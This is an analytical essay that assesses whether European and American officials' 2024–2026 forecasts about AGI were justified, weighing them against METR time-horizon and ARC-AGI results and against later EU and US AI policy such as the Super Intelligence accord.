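As of October 2026, her remark looks much better than it did when the scientists complained. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least four doublings since early 2025, near the top of the range METR gave before the speech. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyses METR's data, finds that the time people need for a task is, overall, a good guide to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

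Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected and that several systems had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. AI had clearly met the loosest reading of her words.

A verdict on von der Leyen based on the latest ARC puzzle results would have changed from gullible to farsighted between the spring and autumn of 2026. The winner of the 2025 ARC contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with limited computing power, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In March 2026 the test's makers released a successor with interactive puzzles, and that month's version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best leading model scored 0.37%. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software.

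If most researchers agree by December that AI has approached human reasoning, her claim will have come true. But she would have made it just as confidently if the executives had been wrong, because its basis would have been the same. If her office had used the same method in 2016 and repeated three executives' predictions about driverless cars, it would have been wrong.

A success is still evidence about how reliable the executives' forecasts are. A critic might think it equally likely that their dated forecasts come true 20% of the time or 60% of the time, an average of 40%. One success makes the 60% rate three times as probable as the 20% rate and raises the average to 50%. A failure would lower it to about 33%. Speechwriters should take the result into account in their next speech, but they couldn't have done so in May 2025.

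It is also a mistake to think a claim is probably false because executives with something to sell made it. Their making the claim is evidence against it only if they are more likely to make it when it is false, and nobody has shown that AI executives predict progress more often when none is coming. They also see unreleased systems. OpenAI's staff knew about o3's scores before Bengio did, and an outsider who dismissed their optimism in November 2024 would have been surprised in December.

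### A citation error that needed no hindsight

Another commissioner made a mistake that anyone could have caught on the day. On 25 September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said in a speech that AI could increase patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business, a research policy news service, traced the figure to a paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had posted in December 2024. He reported that researchers with AI tools discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

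MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, four months before the speech, saying it had no confidence in the data and asking for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. Newspapers had covered this widely.

The link between the speech and the paper is an inference, though a strong one. None of the materials scientists Science|Business asked could name another possible source. A Commission spokesperson didn't deny the link and pointed to other studies, including a *Nature* article that doesn't discuss patents.

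Judging this error doesn't require estimating how fast AI will improve, because the figure Zaharieva cited had no support, even if AI does increase patent filings by 40% by 2030. The error also doesn't invalidate her wider policy. The Commission set aside nearly €100 million for AI in science in 2026 and 2027, and Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth, one of the scientists interviewed, said machine learning had been speeding up work on materials for the past 20 years.

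Von der Leyen's statement is harder to judge because it was a forecast of an ill-defined event. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, made a claim about the present, which is easier to check. Shrishak and Birhane quote him as saying in 2025 that machines surpassed humans in "our intelligence" for the first time. The best models at the time still failed at many tasks that ordinary people find easy, so his claim, read literally, was excessive when he made it.

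### Two American calls to take AGI seriously

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China does. It used a demanding definition of AGI, systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and gave no date or probability for reaching it. The interim safety report, published that May, had found no agreed way of predicting progress, so a confident date would have been hard to support.

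Their proposal matters more than their forecast. Suppose the programme costs $100 billion and is worth $500 billion if AGI arrives while it is running and the programme secures an American lead. If it has a 50% chance of making that difference, it is worth funding only if AGI is more than 40% likely in that time. But American companies were already spending heavily on the same goal. If a public programme had only a 20% chance of making the difference, it would merely break even if AGI were certain to arrive, so no forecast could justify it.

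The calculation leaves out the possibility that China would respond with a crash programme, which would raise the threshold further. The commissioners also didn't show what public money would add to private investment, as they needed to. On the case they made, the recommendation was excessive, even though someone who shared their concern about AGI could have been within the range. Funding a few analysts to find out whether China was racing towards AGI would have had a far lower threshold.

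Ben Buchanan, who had just left the White House, forecast in March 2025 that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, Understanding AI reports. METR's paper came out about two weeks after his interview with Klein, so it was available as evidence for von der Leyen's forecast but not for his.

The researchers' survey implies roughly a 12% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the end of 2029, if the chance is again spread evenly. "Transformative" is a looser term, since AI could change the economy or warfare without matching people at everything. Given the o3 results and the forecasts of laboratory leaders, discounted for their interests, a careful person could have defended any probability from about 15% to 65%. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55% to 80%, which overlaps the top of that range. Buchanan's forecast was bold but defensible on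 a loose definition, and excessive if he meant AGI in the demanding sense.

He may also have seen classified assessments or unreleased results. If so, outsiders would have reason to ask for his evidence rather than accept his number without it. His forecast was at least his own judgement, covered nearly five years rather than one, and came with an admission that he didn't have a full plan.

### Official positions in 2026

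European officials have since talked more about dependence on American AI than about the date of AGI. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a package of technology laws, including the plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity. Fortune (2026) reports that the package targets an estimated €422 billion of investment. Von der Leyen justified the package by saying that Europe couldn't rely on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. This weakens the complaint that the data centre target rests on speculation about AGI, because dependence on foreign suppliers would be a reason for the target even if AI stopped improving.

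That dependence had consequences later in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) describes an industry taken by surprise. The Commission responded that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners and presented the episode as another reason for technological independence (Euronews, 2026).

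The Commission was slower to gain the ability to examine models. In May 2026 it welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5 and was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Von der Leyen had proposed at Bletchley that a European AI Office should oversee the most advanced models and help develop tests for them. The UK set up its institute the same month. Expertise and testing would have been worth funding at a much lower probability than the one implied by "we expect this to happen already next year". If the Commission even partly believed that forecast, it was late in getting access, while its president's language was excessive.

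By August 2026 von der Leyen was describing AI as an "economic and technological battle" and a source of productivity. The National (2026) quotes her telling French employers that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to their American competitors and now had to expand its use. A claim about the pace of adoption can be checked against business surveys, unlike a forecast that AI will match human reasoning.

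Officials in Washington have adopted stronger terms than "AGI". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026).

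Companies can sign an agreement about superintelligence without believing that it is near, so the accord's name isn't a forecast. The request for outside auditors is easier to judge. It was justified at any probability in the range, because auditors cost little compared with the losses that officials say they fear. But the accord has no legal force, and the government had earlier dropped a proposed rule that would have required a handful of companies to report their safety tests. Mandatory reporting costs little more than voluntary reporting and still applies if a company changes its mind. Officials who talk about "superintelligence" but rely on voluntary reporting are acting later than their own language implies they should.
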